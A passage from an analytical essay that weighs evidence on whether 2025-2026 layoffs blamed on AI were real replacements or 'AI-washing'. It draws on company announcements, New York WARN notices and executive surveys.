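In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) are sceptical of most layoffs blamed on AI but accept that companies selling AI have a credible reason to reorganise around it. They call this "ordinary corporate restructuring around a revenue opportunity". They had IBM and SAP in mind, but the description also fits Autodesk and Atlassian.

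The Irish Times noted that share prices had fallen at many of the software companies cutting staff, in a sell-off triggered by AI, and that these companies were now trying to shift towards the technology. AI can also cost people their jobs by taking away their employer's customers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers went for answers. Both laid off workers after AI reduced demand for their services. An employer in that position could truthfully blame AI for job losses, but "we are investing in AI" sounds better than "our customers are leaving". The announcements from Autodesk and Atlassian don't show how much of their cuts was due to investment in AI and how much to lost customers.

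### Claims that AI can do the work

HP's plan is a fairly clear case of an anticipatory cut. Its chief executive, Enrique Lores, told investors in November 2025 that the company saw "a significant opportunity to embed AI into HP", and that this would lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts in the coming years. Because HP spread the cuts over several years, it could in principle wait until each tool worked before removing the jobs, and stop if the tools disappointed, which an employer that makes all its cuts in the first week cannot do.

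Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs in February. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team, "using the tools we’re building, can do more and do it better", The Irish Times reported. His claim that a smaller team can already do more is the boldest in any of the announcements from these three months, though "the tools we’re building" suggests that some of the tools weren't finished.

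The timing also makes the statement hard to accept entirely. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Dorsey pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025. If those improvements made the cuts possible, Block had only a few months to start using the new models, find out which jobs they could cover and reorganise the remaining staff. It might have managed this in parts of its software development, but for 4,000 jobs it seems much more likely that Block was partly counting on gains it hadn't yet made.

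Narayanan and Kapoor go further and treat the case as a classic example of AI-washing. They write that Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under "massive financial pressure", but they give no figures for the pressure. They also quote Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, who complained that the company had forced AI on its staff and saw "very limited gains in productivity". Takeda quit despite Block's offer of a 75% raise to stay.

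Takeda's account is useful because it comes from someone who used the tools and gave up a lot of money to leave. But it is one person's view from one team, and an employee who objected to being pushed towards AI may not have been looking for its benefits. The raise could mean that AI tools had made each remaining worker far more productive and so worth paying more to keep, or that the company had just realised it had dismissed too many people.

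The rapid hiring is better evidence against Dorsey's explanation, because it may have left Block with staff it didn't need. If Block had 1,000 surplus employees, it could dismiss them, adopt an AI tool that did nothing, and still get the same amount of work done a year later. Replacement claims are therefore hard to test in general, since output would hold steady after a cut whether AI had replaced the staff or they had been surplus. An outsider would need to compare teams that used AI heavily with similar teams that didn't. Without such a comparison, Block's statement is best read as a mixture of a few real savings, a large bet and a correction of earlier hiring, in unknown proportions.

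LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026) groups Block with Atlassian, but the accusation fits Block much better. Evidence that AI tools had done little for productivity would undermine Dorsey's claim, but it wouldn't show that Atlassian was lying about where it planned to spend its money.

Salesforce has the strongest case that AI replaced workers. The company, which sells sales and customer-service software, cut 4,000 customer-support positions in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, cited the cuts to The Irish Times as an example of AI already affecting customer-service jobs. Her opinion carries some weight because Forrester had warned in January that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature AI system ready to take over.

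The type of work also helps Salesforce. Support staff answer many similar questions, mostly in writing, and the company already has records of past questions and answers. If an AI system resolves half of the questions without help, people have half as much left to do. At Harbour Claims, by contrast, the tool freed only part of each handler's week. Customer support was also one of the areas where MIT NANDA found layoffs in its interviews.

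Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so saying that they replaced its own staff also advertises them. An ordinary employer would have less to gain from such a claim. The 4,000 figure counts positions, so it doesn't show how many people left the company and how many moved to other work. Leggett's account also omits how many questions the agents resolved, how often customers had to come back with the same problem, and what Salesforce spent on outside contractors. A chatbot can reduce the number of questions that reach a person either by answering them well or by frustrating customers until they give up.

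Leggett described boards giving managers "mandates" to automate large numbers of customer-service jobs, because boards see these departments as a cost and the departments employ so many people. A manager with such a mandate may cut the jobs before the system is ready. Salesforce probably did replace some of its support work with AI, and its case is more convincing than Block's, but the public evidence doesn't show that AI replaced all 4,000 positions.

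### What employers told New York State

Executives have more freedom in how they describe a layoff to investors than in a legal notice. In March 2025, New York became the first American state to ask about AI in the notice that employers must file before a large layoff under the WARN (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification) law. According to the National Law Review, the form now asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

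Hardly any employers in New York have ticked the box on layoff notices that gives AI as a reason. In February 2026 GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. None gave AI as a reason. The state's labour department confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that one company had ticked the box by late May. That company was Nespresso, whose notice covered 46 people.

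The two counts don't quite agree. *Premium Coffee Machine Maker Nespresso to Lay Off 46* (Singla) dates the notice to 13 January 2026, before GovTech reported that there were none. The earlier count may have missed it, or Nespresso may have changed its answer afterwards. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still said that no notice had cited AI. "None" may also be right in a narrow sense, because the box covers every kind of automation and Narayanan and Kapoor don't report which technology Nespresso named.

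Either figure, none or 46, is tiny. In the Challenger count for 2025, employers blamed AI for about 6% of announced cuts, excluding direct cuts to the federal government. At that rate, notices that blamed technology would have covered about 1,700 of the 28,300 workers in New York.

Part of the gap comes from how the form's question is worded. A company that dismisses salespeople to pay for AI engineers could honestly leave the box empty, because no technology contributed to the layoffs in what seems to be the intended sense. So could a company that is removing managers, as Amazon said it was. Cuts made in anticipation of automation are harder to classify, since the automation hasn't happened yet. The question suits only cuts in which technology has already replaced workers, and few of the employers in the news were claiming that. Geography may also matter, since the form covers jobs in New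 York, while Salesforce, Pinterest and Autodesk all have their headquarters in California.

Employers also have more reason to mention AI on an earnings call, where it can make a layoff sound like progress, than on a government form, where it has no such benefit and might attract questions from officials, unions or reporters. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that employers might under-report AI for this kind of reason, but say they have no specific evidence of it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer.

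Surveys by the New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, offer a partial check, because companies have much less to fear from answering them candidly. The surveys ask businesses in New York and northern New Jersey about AI. In one August round, many more companies were using AI than a year earlier, but very few reported laying anyone off because of it. Some had instead cut back on hiring, which layoff notices don't record. The empty boxes on those notices therefore probably aren't just a result of employers hiding the truth. Layoffs in which AI had clearly taken over the work seem to have been rare in the region, although neither the notices nor the surveys show how rare they were at large technology companies elsewhere.

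Employers sometimes attribute job cuts to AI even in formal documents. According to Tech.co, the annual report of Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, states that the use of AI in its operations has resulted, "and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in an annual report, so this deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast, but the sentence gives no number. The Irish Times attributed Oracle's roughly 21,000 job cuts to increased investment in AI, which would mean that Oracle cut the jobs to fund AI. A former Oracle strategist told the newspaper that staff had felt pressure to use AI and were training something that would eventually replace them. Each of these explanations could be true of different jobs, and the annual report doesn't separate them.

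Other states have since followed New York. Giella reports that Connecticut's rules on AI and layoff notices took effect in October 2026. California passed a law in September that will require employers to give notice when AI causes a mass layoff and require the state to publish a quarterly summary. The law takes effect in July 2027.

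## February 2026: nearly 6,000 executives report on jobs and productivity

At almost the same time as PwC's survey, economists from central banks and universities asked executives directly about jobs. Nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia answered, and the economists published the results in February in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). More than 90% said AI had not changed the number of people their company employed over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. They expected larger effects over the next three years, including a small fall in employment.

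### How the researchers found executives

The economists added the same questions about AI to four existing business surveys:

| Country | Survey | Run by | AI questions asked | Firms (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Survey of Business Uncertainty | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | November 2025 | 1,100 |
| UK | Decision Maker Panel | Bank of England | November 2025 to January 2026 | 2,000 |
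| Germany | Bundesbank Online Panel – Firms | Deutsche Bundesbank | January 2026 | 2,700 |
| Australia | Business Outlook Scenarios Survey | Macquarie University | December 2025 | 600 |

These firm counts come from slides that Yotzov and colleagues presented in June 2026. They total 6,400, more than "nearly 6,000", perhaps because some firms skipped the AI questions.

In Britain, a team at the University of Nottingham phones companies picked at random from those with at least ten employees. The callers confirm each person's employer and job, then direct them to an online questionnaire. The Atlanta Fed, the branch of the US central bank that runs the American survey, also recruits by phone and verifies each respondent's identity. The Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, draws its sample at random from about 1 million firms, according to its *Bundesbank Online Panel* (2026).

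None of these three panels pays its respondents, who take part for other reasons, such as keeping up a relationship with the central bank or seeing the results. A paid online survey attracts people who want the fee, and someone who has never managed anything can claim to be a finance director. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up as much as 80% of a paid sample. An impostor's answers about AI would probably be based more on the news than on any company's payroll.

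Companies that volunteer without pay could still be unusual. To check, the researchers compared ten years of answers with national statistics and found that sales and employment growth in the American and British panels rose and fell with the wider economy. That is somewhat reassuring, but they first adjusted the panel data to have the same average and spread as the official figures. The comparison therefore shows that the timing matches, but can't show that the panels' firms grow at the same rate as other firms.

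The Australian panel is the weakest of the four. In the February version of the paper, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that they didn't pay respondents in the other three panels and relied on checks for false answers in the Australian one. The Australian results are also unweighted and differ most from the rest.

### Who answered

The headline of Rogelberg (2026), *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*, is wrong about the respondents, though the article correctly lists chief financial officers and other executives as well. *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, a set of slides by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), shows that 64.4% of the British panel's respondents between 2017 and 2025 were finance chiefs, 13.8% were chief executives, 14.8% were other senior managers and 7.1% had other jobs. At that rate, about 280 of the survey's 2,000 British respondents were chief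 executives. In the American panel, about 30% of respondents were not chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

This doesn't make the answers worse, because a finance chief probably knows the headcount and sales figures at least as well as the chief executive does, and has less need to sound excited about AI. But "thousands of CEOs just admitted" suggests that the people who announce layoffs were confessing, when most of the British respondents, at least, worked in finance.

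### The questions and the answers

The survey asked how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years". A matching question on labour productivity asked about "the volume of sales per employee". Respondents chose one of five answers, and the researchers later gave each answer a score so that they could calculate averages:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
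| Negative effect of more than 5% | −7.5% |
| Negative effect of less than 5% | −2.5% |
| No impact | 0 |
| Positive effect of less than 5% | +2.5% |
| Positive effect of more than 5% | +7.5% |

Harbour Claims would answer "no impact" to both questions while it has its AI tool and all its staff. Once it cuts four jobs and keeps its clients, it would report a small negative effect on jobs and a small positive one on productivity, each about 4%. If it had cut the four jobs because clients left, it should again answer "no impact", because the questions cover only changes that AI caused. A layoff announcement doesn't establish whether AI caused the cuts.

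These are the main results:

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on employment, past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | More than 90% |
| No effect on productivity, past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Average effect on productivity, past three years | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% |
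| Average effect on employment, past three years | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | 0.00% |
| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% |

The researchers weighted the American, British and German answers by employment, so larger employers count for more. Although they write of "firms", the American figure of 89% is therefore closer to the share of workers whose employer saw no effect on jobs than to the share of companies that saw none. This makes the survey more relevant to layoffs than PwC's, which didn't adjust for company size.

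The survey counted a firm as using AI if the respondent chose any item from a list that included text generation, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. The most common use was text generation, at 41% of firms. A US Census Bureau survey put the share of American businesses using AI at only about 18% in December 2025. The slides from March suggest that the people who fill in the Census form are too junior to know whether their firm uses AI, which may explain part of the gap. Employment weighting probably explains some of it too, since large firms are more likely to use AI.

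The 31% of firms that didn't use AI could hardly have seen an effect from it. If every firm that reported a change in productivity was a user, about 16% of users saw a change (11% of all firms out of the 69% that used AI). So lack of adoption isn't the main explanation for the weak results, although shallow or recent adoption may be. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and the end of the year, so some of them had used it for well under a year. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it at work.

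### From five answers to an average

Across the four countries, 60% of respondents expected AI to have no impact on productivity, 25% expected a small gain and 12% a large one, leaving about 3% who expected a loss.

- The small gains add 25% × 2.5 = 0.625.
- The large gains add 12% × 7.5 = 0.9.
- The losses, if they were all small, subtract 3% × 2.5 = 0.075.

The total is 1.45%, and Yotzov and colleagues report 1.44%. More than half of it comes from the 12% who expected a large gain, and that contribution assumes "more than 5%" means 7.5%. If they expected 15%, the average would be about 2.4%, and if they expected 6%, about 1.3%. The table's two decimal places make these averages look far more exact than they are.

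By the same method, AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over the past three years. At a company with Harbour's sales of $200,000 per employee, that would be an extra $580 in sales per employee. Almost any price change or new contract would hide an effect of that size.

AI's average effect on employment was zero, but some firms had cut jobs because of it. In the United States, 11% of respondents (weighted by employment) reported an effect, and the average was −0.09%. If all the effects were small, about 7% must have reported a fall in employment and 4% a rise to produce that average. In Germany and Australia, slightly more of the effects were increases.

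About 160 million people work in the United States, so the survey's estimate of 0.09% equals roughly 140,000 jobs. By the end of 2025, employers in the Challenger count had attributed 71,825 job cuts since 2023 to AI. Both figures are rough, and they measure different things, since the survey's estimate is a net one and includes vacancies that companies never filled. But they are close enough that the executives' answers are compatible with AI having cost tens of thousands of Americans their jobs. An effect of this size is very hard to see in a country's total employment, even though it is easy to see in the news.

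British job losses extended beyond the industries in the headlines. Information and communications firms reported the largest productivity gain from AI of any industry, 0.8%, but a fall in employment of only 0.2%. Hotels and restaurants, and transport and storage firms, reported falls of 0.4%.

### What executives expected next

About 26% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next three years, including 8% who expected a fall of more than 5%. Another 63% expected no change. The average forecast was a 0.7% fall in employment and a 1.4% rise in productivity, which together imply about 0.8% more output.

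Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the paper, found these forecasts more striking than the weak results so far. In the March slides, he called the expected productivity gains "huge" and said the survey had led him to "significantly change" his views in favour of faster growth. Many news reports were citing the same survey as evidence that AI doesn't work.

The combined forecast of −0.7% understates the job losses that American and British executives expected. Yotzov and colleagues weighted each of the four countries by its number of responses. Germany supplied around 40% of the responses, and its executives expected almost no change in employment. The researchers applied the 0.7% to the roughly 250 million people employed in the four countries and got 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. The American forecast of −1.2% alone amounts to about 1.9 million fewer jobs in a workforce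 of 160 million. Calculating the change for each country separately and adding the results gives a total loss closer to 2.4 million.

British executives had also become more pessimistic about jobs. In early 2025 they expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the end of the year they expected 1.4%. Such expectations could lead employers to cut jobs in anticipation, and they were growing while most of the same executives saw no effect yet. This lends some support to employers who said they were cutting because of what AI would soon do, since the executives shared these expectations with central banks and universities rather than investors.

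However, executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more existing employees leaving. A British company with 1,000 staff and an average forecast would have 14 fewer jobs after three years because of AI. About nine of those would come from reduced hiring and about five from extra departures, some of which might be voluntary.

The two-thirds figure is based on few answers. The researchers asked the question in only a sixth of the British sample, and only of firms that already expected AI to reduce their workforce. A sixth of 2,000 is about 330 firms, and if around three in ten of them expected a reduction, the figure is based on about 100 companies. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulated the paper, repeats the figure without mentioning that it is British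 or that it comes from part of the sample.

In December 2025, the economists also put the questions about jobs and productivity to about 3,000 American employees. The employees expected AI to increase employment at their own workplace by about 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected a 1.2% decrease. This is a fairer comparison than the one in the paper's abstract, which uses the 0.7% decrease expected by executives overall. Employees also expected a smaller productivity gain than American executives did, 0.9% compared with 2.3%.

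Executives decide how many people to hire, so they are probably the better guide to hiring plans. But they may be overestimating what AI will do, and employees see more of what happens when people try to use it. If the executives are right, many workers will be unpleasantly surprised, more often by having trouble finding a job than by losing one.

### Why some reports said 80% and others 90%

The survey's best-known result has two versions. In the abstract of the February paper, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that "over 80%" of firms reported no impact "on either employment or productivity". A few pages later, they put the share at more than 90% for employment and 89% for productivity. In the March revision, they changed the figure in the abstract to "nine-in-ten". The country results stayed the same.

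The paper doesn't explain the 80%, but it seems to come from combining the answers to two questions. Slightly under 10% of respondents reported an effect on employment, and 11% reported one on productivity. If these were all different firms, about 20% saw at least one effect and just over 80% saw neither. If the two groups overlapped as much as possible, 89% saw neither. "Over 80%" therefore safely describes the share of firms that saw neither effect, while "nine in ten" accurately describes the share that reported no effect on each question separately.

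News reports gave different figures. Tom's Hardware's *Over 80 percent of companies report no productivity gains from AI* applied the lower figure, over 80%, to productivity alone, although the paper's figure for productivity was 89%. The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?* also used "more than 80%", quoting The Register, and said the NBER had surveyed the executives, although the NBER only circulated the paper. Rogelberg had already written "nearly 90%" in February, before the revision, so publication dates don't fully explain the difference between reports.

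Both figures stayed in circulation. A Federal Reserve research listing from July 2026 still carried the old abstract of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues. In August, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) used the higher figure. Anyone who saw the two headlines in order might have thought AI's results were getting worse, but the executives had answered only once.

### Limits of the estimates

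The answer categories are too broad to distinguish a modest reduction from a drastic one. A company that dismissed 40% of its staff because of AI would get the same score, −7.5%, as one that cut 6%. Amazon's 30,000 job cuts were less than 2% of its total workforce, so even if Amazon had blamed AI for all of them, they would have counted as a small negative effect, the same as a 100-person firm not replacing one employee who left.

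Amazon's answer would also have been only one of about 1,100 in the American panel, so these averages, like PwC's, are weak evidence about the largest employers. The American answers also date from November 2025, before most of the announcements that made the news in early 2026. The researchers planned their next round for May to July.

Like PwC's respondents, the executives had to estimate what would have happened without AI, and they had little time to do it. A presentation published by ESCoE (2025), a British research centre for economic statistics, describes the Decision Maker Panel as a survey that takes five to ten minutes. An executive who knows of no AI-related layoffs will probably choose "no impact", even if two departments stopped replacing people who left. Executives can also overstate AI's effects. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity,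 and the Workforce*, found that finance chiefs and other executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than the researchers could measure.

Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts on the grounds that past predictions of sales and employment growth by executives in their panels line up "tightly" with what happened a year later. But in one set of about 36,000 sales forecasts, the slope of actual growth against predicted growth was 0.49, so a firm that expected to grow ten percentage points faster than another grew only about five points faster on average. The forecasts clearly contain information, but executives exaggerate the differences. These were also forecasts of total growth over one year, which a company can check against its accounts. Executives have had no practice at forecasting how much AI alone will change employment over three years, because nobody can check such a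 forecast.

The survey also covers only companies that already exist. AI may create jobs at firms that nobody has founded yet, and Yotzov and colleagues note that Americans have been starting businesses much faster since 2021 than they did before the pandemic. They also didn't ask executives to predict how many jobs other companies could add if higher productivity raises incomes and spending. The forecast of 0.7% fewer jobs therefore doesn't apply to the whole economy.

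The survey also misses some job losses. A company that AI drove out of business before November 2025 had no executive left to respond. Like the Challenger count, the survey can miss jobs lost at a contractor that lost a client to AI.

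## February 2026: the argument from weak returns to doubtful layoffs

In February 2026 journalists began to cite the two surveys as a reason to doubt employers who blamed AI for job cuts. PwC had found that 56% of chief executives saw neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and about nine in ten executives in the four-country survey had seen no effect on jobs, so it seemed unlikely that AI was doing the work of the people being laid off. These findings are a good reason to question an employer who says AI has already replaced its staff. They are a weaker reason to question one who expects AI to replace staff later, and almost no reason to question one who is cutting jobs to pay for AI.

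### Who made the accusation, and on what evidence

Most people who suspected AI-washing relied on labour-market data or what they knew about particular companies, not on the surveys. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) came out on 7 January, 12 days before PwC's results. It argued that if AI were replacing large numbers of workers, productivity would be growing faster than before. In most places it wasn't, though the firm added that this could soon change.

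*AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Oxford Economics also compared AI-attributed cuts with ordinary job losses. Between 1.5 and 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs each month. Employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, roughly 0.3% of job losses over that period.

The productivity test can rule out replacement on a large scale, but it can't show whether a company's layoff announcement is false. About 135 million Americans work for private employers. If AI had taken over 55,000 of their jobs and output had stayed the same, output per worker would have risen by 0.04%, far too little to notice in national statistics. Productivity growth would have looked just as weak even if every employer that blamed AI for layoffs had been telling the truth.

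The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, looked at the mix of occupations. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains that if generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. The researchers found that the mix was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) says a later report from the lab also found that people from jobs highly exposed to AI weren't staying unemployed for longer.

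SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, warns that AI could also be creating "pockets of disruption", or damage to particular groups, that are hard to see in national figures like these. Young workers are the best-known possible example. According to Yotzov and colleagues' summary, Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, and colleagues used payroll records to estimate that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. But most of the AI-washing debate was about layoffs, and companies can reduce employment in this age group without any, just by hiring fewer graduates.

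Forrester came closest to examining the companies that announced AI-driven layoffs. Its *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* warned that many of them had no mature AI ready to take over. According to IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*, Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder's team had asked whether such companies had a mature system, running at scale, that could replace the affected roles. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," Gownder said.

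If that figure is right, it is much stronger evidence against replacement claims than either survey, because it concerns the employers who made the announcements. But Gownder's remark doesn't make clear how many companies the team asked or how it judged a system to be mature. Forrester also advises companies on how to adopt technology, and its press release recommends investing in employees' AI skills.

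The New York Times article of 1 February, which the Oman Observer reprinted, drew on Forrester, the Yale research, the Challenger count and interviews, but cited no survey of returns. Zillman's Fortune article of 10 February used much the same evidence. Zillman also wrote that AI was far from delivering massive productivity gains in many industries, but gave no source.

Rogelberg, also at Fortune, was the main writer to bring the surveys into the discussion. The 2 February article about the Yale report discussed AI-washing at length and mentioned PwC's 56% near the end. On 17 February Rogelberg presented the executive survey as a puzzle about productivity and accused no one over layoffs. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026), which Fortune published two days later and updated in May, cites the survey's result on employment as part of the background to AI-washing. None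 of these articles sets out the reasoning from the surveys to the accusation. They present the two close together, and readers have to make the connection themselves.

The connection predates both surveys. In November 2025, a column in the Taipei Times (2025) challenged the idea that investment in AI could pay off only by destroying jobs on a massive scale. The columnist pointed to MIT NANDA's 95% figure and the observation that AI tools "are not just drop-ins that seamlessly replace workers". The observation is sound, but the 95% figure was the least reliable one available.

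Economists also used the survey data to support a narrower claim. In January, Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, cited the British panel to support the view that evidence of AI-driven job losses in Britain was limited. This conclusion is about the whole country, which the panel measures, and it doesn't assume that anyone lied.

### Altman's remark

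Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the accusation at the India AI Impact Summit in February. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that "there's some AI washing", in which people blame AI for "layoffs that they would otherwise do". In the same sentence, Altman said there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". He didn't know how much there was of each, and expected the real effect to become noticeable in the next few years.

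OpenAI benefits when companies believe its products can do people's jobs, so Altman was speaking against its interest when he said that some employers exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. But a company whose product frightens workers may also benefit when layoffs are attributed to other causes. Altman offered no evidence for either part of his remark.

The phrase "layoffs that they would otherwise do" is still useful because it shows what someone would need to establish to call a layoff AI-washing, namely that the employer would have made the same cuts without AI. The executive survey asked how AI had changed a company's total number of employees, but neither survey asked whether any particular layoff would have happened without AI.

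### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument from the surveys to the accusation goes roughly like this:

1. Most companies have had no significant financial return from AI, and most have seen no effect on employment or productivity.
2. If AI had taken over a company's work, its costs would have fallen or its sales per employee would have risen.
3. So AI has not taken over much work at most companies.
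4. Some companies nevertheless name AI as a reason for cutting jobs.
5. So many of those companies are probably cutting jobs for some other reason.

The first step is true, as long as "no significant return" isn't read as "zero". The second is mostly right, but has an exception that affects PwC's survey much more than the executive survey.

Suppose Harbour Claims' tool costs $440,000 a year instead of $120,000. Harbour dismisses four people, saves $320,000 in wages and spends all of it on the tool. Its sales remain $20 million and its costs $18 million. Harbour's chief executive would truthfully tell PwC that AI had brought no financial benefit, even though AI was doing the work of four people. The executive survey would show a productivity gain, because Harbour now has 96 employees instead of 100 and sales per employee have risen by about 4%. The executive survey's result on productivity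 is therefore better evidence against replacement than PwC's result on returns.

The main problem is the jump from the third step to the fifth, which assumes that companies blaming AI for job cuts resemble most companies, and that they all claim AI has taken over the work.

The second assumption holds for a replacement claim, and the surveys are evidence against the employer's claim. A company that says AI already does the work of 1,000 former employees is claiming a result that few of the surveyed executives had seen by late 2025. The claim could still be true, but the company should have evidence for it, such as a working system and a steady volume of work.

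When an employer cuts jobs in anticipation of AI's effects, poor returns so far are a reason to doubt its forecast. They give little reason to doubt that the employer believes the forecast, since about a quarter of the executives in the four-country survey also expected AI to reduce their workforce within three years. Forrester defines AI-washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation", so an employer can do this without making a false statement about what AI does today. Proving it would require evidence about the employer's motives, such as a budget target set before the AI plan.

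Poor returns are almost no reason to doubt an employer that says it cut jobs to fund AI. If anything, they make that explanation more believable, because AI had raised costs at 22% of the companies in PwC's survey, and those companies have to cover the increase somehow. Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report* says that Oxford Economics found disruption in sectors where AI suits the routine tasks, but thought it often reflected "budget reallocations rather than direct substitution of workers". An employer that dismisses salespeople and spends their wages on AI is telling the truth when it gives AI as the reason, even if all the money is wasted. Shareholders might cite PwC's survey to question that spending, but the survey doesn't show that the employer misled the people it dismissed.

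Much of the coverage did not distinguish between these cases. Amazon featured prominently in February articles about AI-washing, but its January memo had blamed bureaucracy and hadn't mentioned AI, so even if that explanation was false, it wasn't AI-washing.

### One company among many

Companies that blame layoffs on AI are not a random sample of companies, so they may not share the weak AI returns that most companies report. Those weak returns are therefore not in themselves a reason to doubt the companies' explanation for the layoffs.

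Among 1,000 companies that answered as the American panel did, about 890 would report that AI had no effect on jobs, about 70 a fall and about 40 a rise. If ten of the 1,000 had publicly blamed AI for layoffs, all ten could be among the 70 where AI did reduce staff or among the 890 where it didn't, and the survey results would be identical. Telling these cases apart would require matching the announcements with the survey answers, and neither PwC nor Yotzov and colleagues have published anything that allows it.

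Selection could work in either direction. Companies that use AI heavily are more likely to be able to replace people with it and to mention it. But companies in financial trouble are more likely to cut staff, and they have the most to gain from a flattering explanation.

The surveys are still useful as a starting point. If an outsider knows nothing else about a company, PwC's results suggest about a one-in-four chance that AI had lowered its costs by late 2025. Details about the company should then change that estimate a lot. AI is more likely to have lowered costs at a software company that has run an AI support system for a year than at a manufacturer that bought chatbot subscriptions last month.

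Employers could make it much easier to check whether AI caused their layoffs. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, told Quartz (2026) that AI gives executives a reason for layoffs that is "difficult to disprove", because its effects are complicated. He suggested that companies break down their job cuts by cause, saying that "investors can handle complexity". Of 500 job cuts, for example, an employer might attribute 150 to the automation of specific back-office work and the other 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. Outsiders could then check whether the company still does that back-office work, and who does it.

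### Comparing the survey with announced cuts

Tens of thousands of job cuts attributed to AI are compatible with "no effect" at nine in ten firms, because even a small average effect on a very large workforce can affect many people.

The executives' average estimate of −0.09% came to about 140,000 jobs when applied to all US workers. But the panel covers businesses, so private employment is the better base, and 0.09% of 135 million private-sector jobs is about 120,000.

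Employers attributed 79,449 job cuts to AI from 2023 through January 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026). The survey took place in November 2025, so leaving out January's 7,624 cuts gives a fairer total of 71,825.

| Measure | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Net fall in private employment due to AI, from executives' estimates | About 120,000 |
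| The same, allowing for sampling error in a simple random sample | About 65,000 to 175,000 |
| Reductions only, before subtracting jobs that AI added | About 245,000 |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, 2023 to 2025 | 71,825 |

The range in the second row is a rough calculation. If 11% of about 1,100 firms reported an effect and all the effects were small, the 90% margin of error is about 0.04 percentage points, or 55,000 jobs. Yotzov and colleagues weighted the answers by employment, which gives a few large firms a lot of influence, so the true margin is wider and the range may well include zero.

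The Challenger count is a gross figure that adds up cuts and leaves out any jobs the same companies create, whereas the survey's 0.09% is net. If every effect was small, about 7.3% of respondents reported a fall and 3.7% a rise, and the falls alone come to about 245,000 jobs. Many of those jobs would have disappeared because companies stopped hiring, which Challenger doesn't count. British executives expected about a third of future reductions to come from existing employees leaving. A third of 245,000 is about 80,000, close to the Challenger total, but with this many assumptions the match is probably luck.

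The scoring matters even more than the sampling. Yotzov and colleagues treated every fall of less than 5% as a fall of 2.5%. If small effects, whether rises or falls, averaged 1% instead, the net loss would be only about 50,000 jobs, and employers would have announced more AI-related cuts than the executives' answers imply. Announcements can also overstate dismissals. Peter Cappelli told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to please the stock market but never carried out.

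The two totals are roughly equal, but that doesn't show that the employers who announced the cuts gave the real reason for them. The totals could be just as close if a few famous firms blamed AI for unrelated layoffs while thousands of small firms quietly left vacancies unfilled because of AI.

### Other explanations for the cuts

S&P Global, a financial data company that surveys businesses about AI, concluded that other factors were probably at least as important as AI in many recent headcount reductions. The commentators suggested several, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

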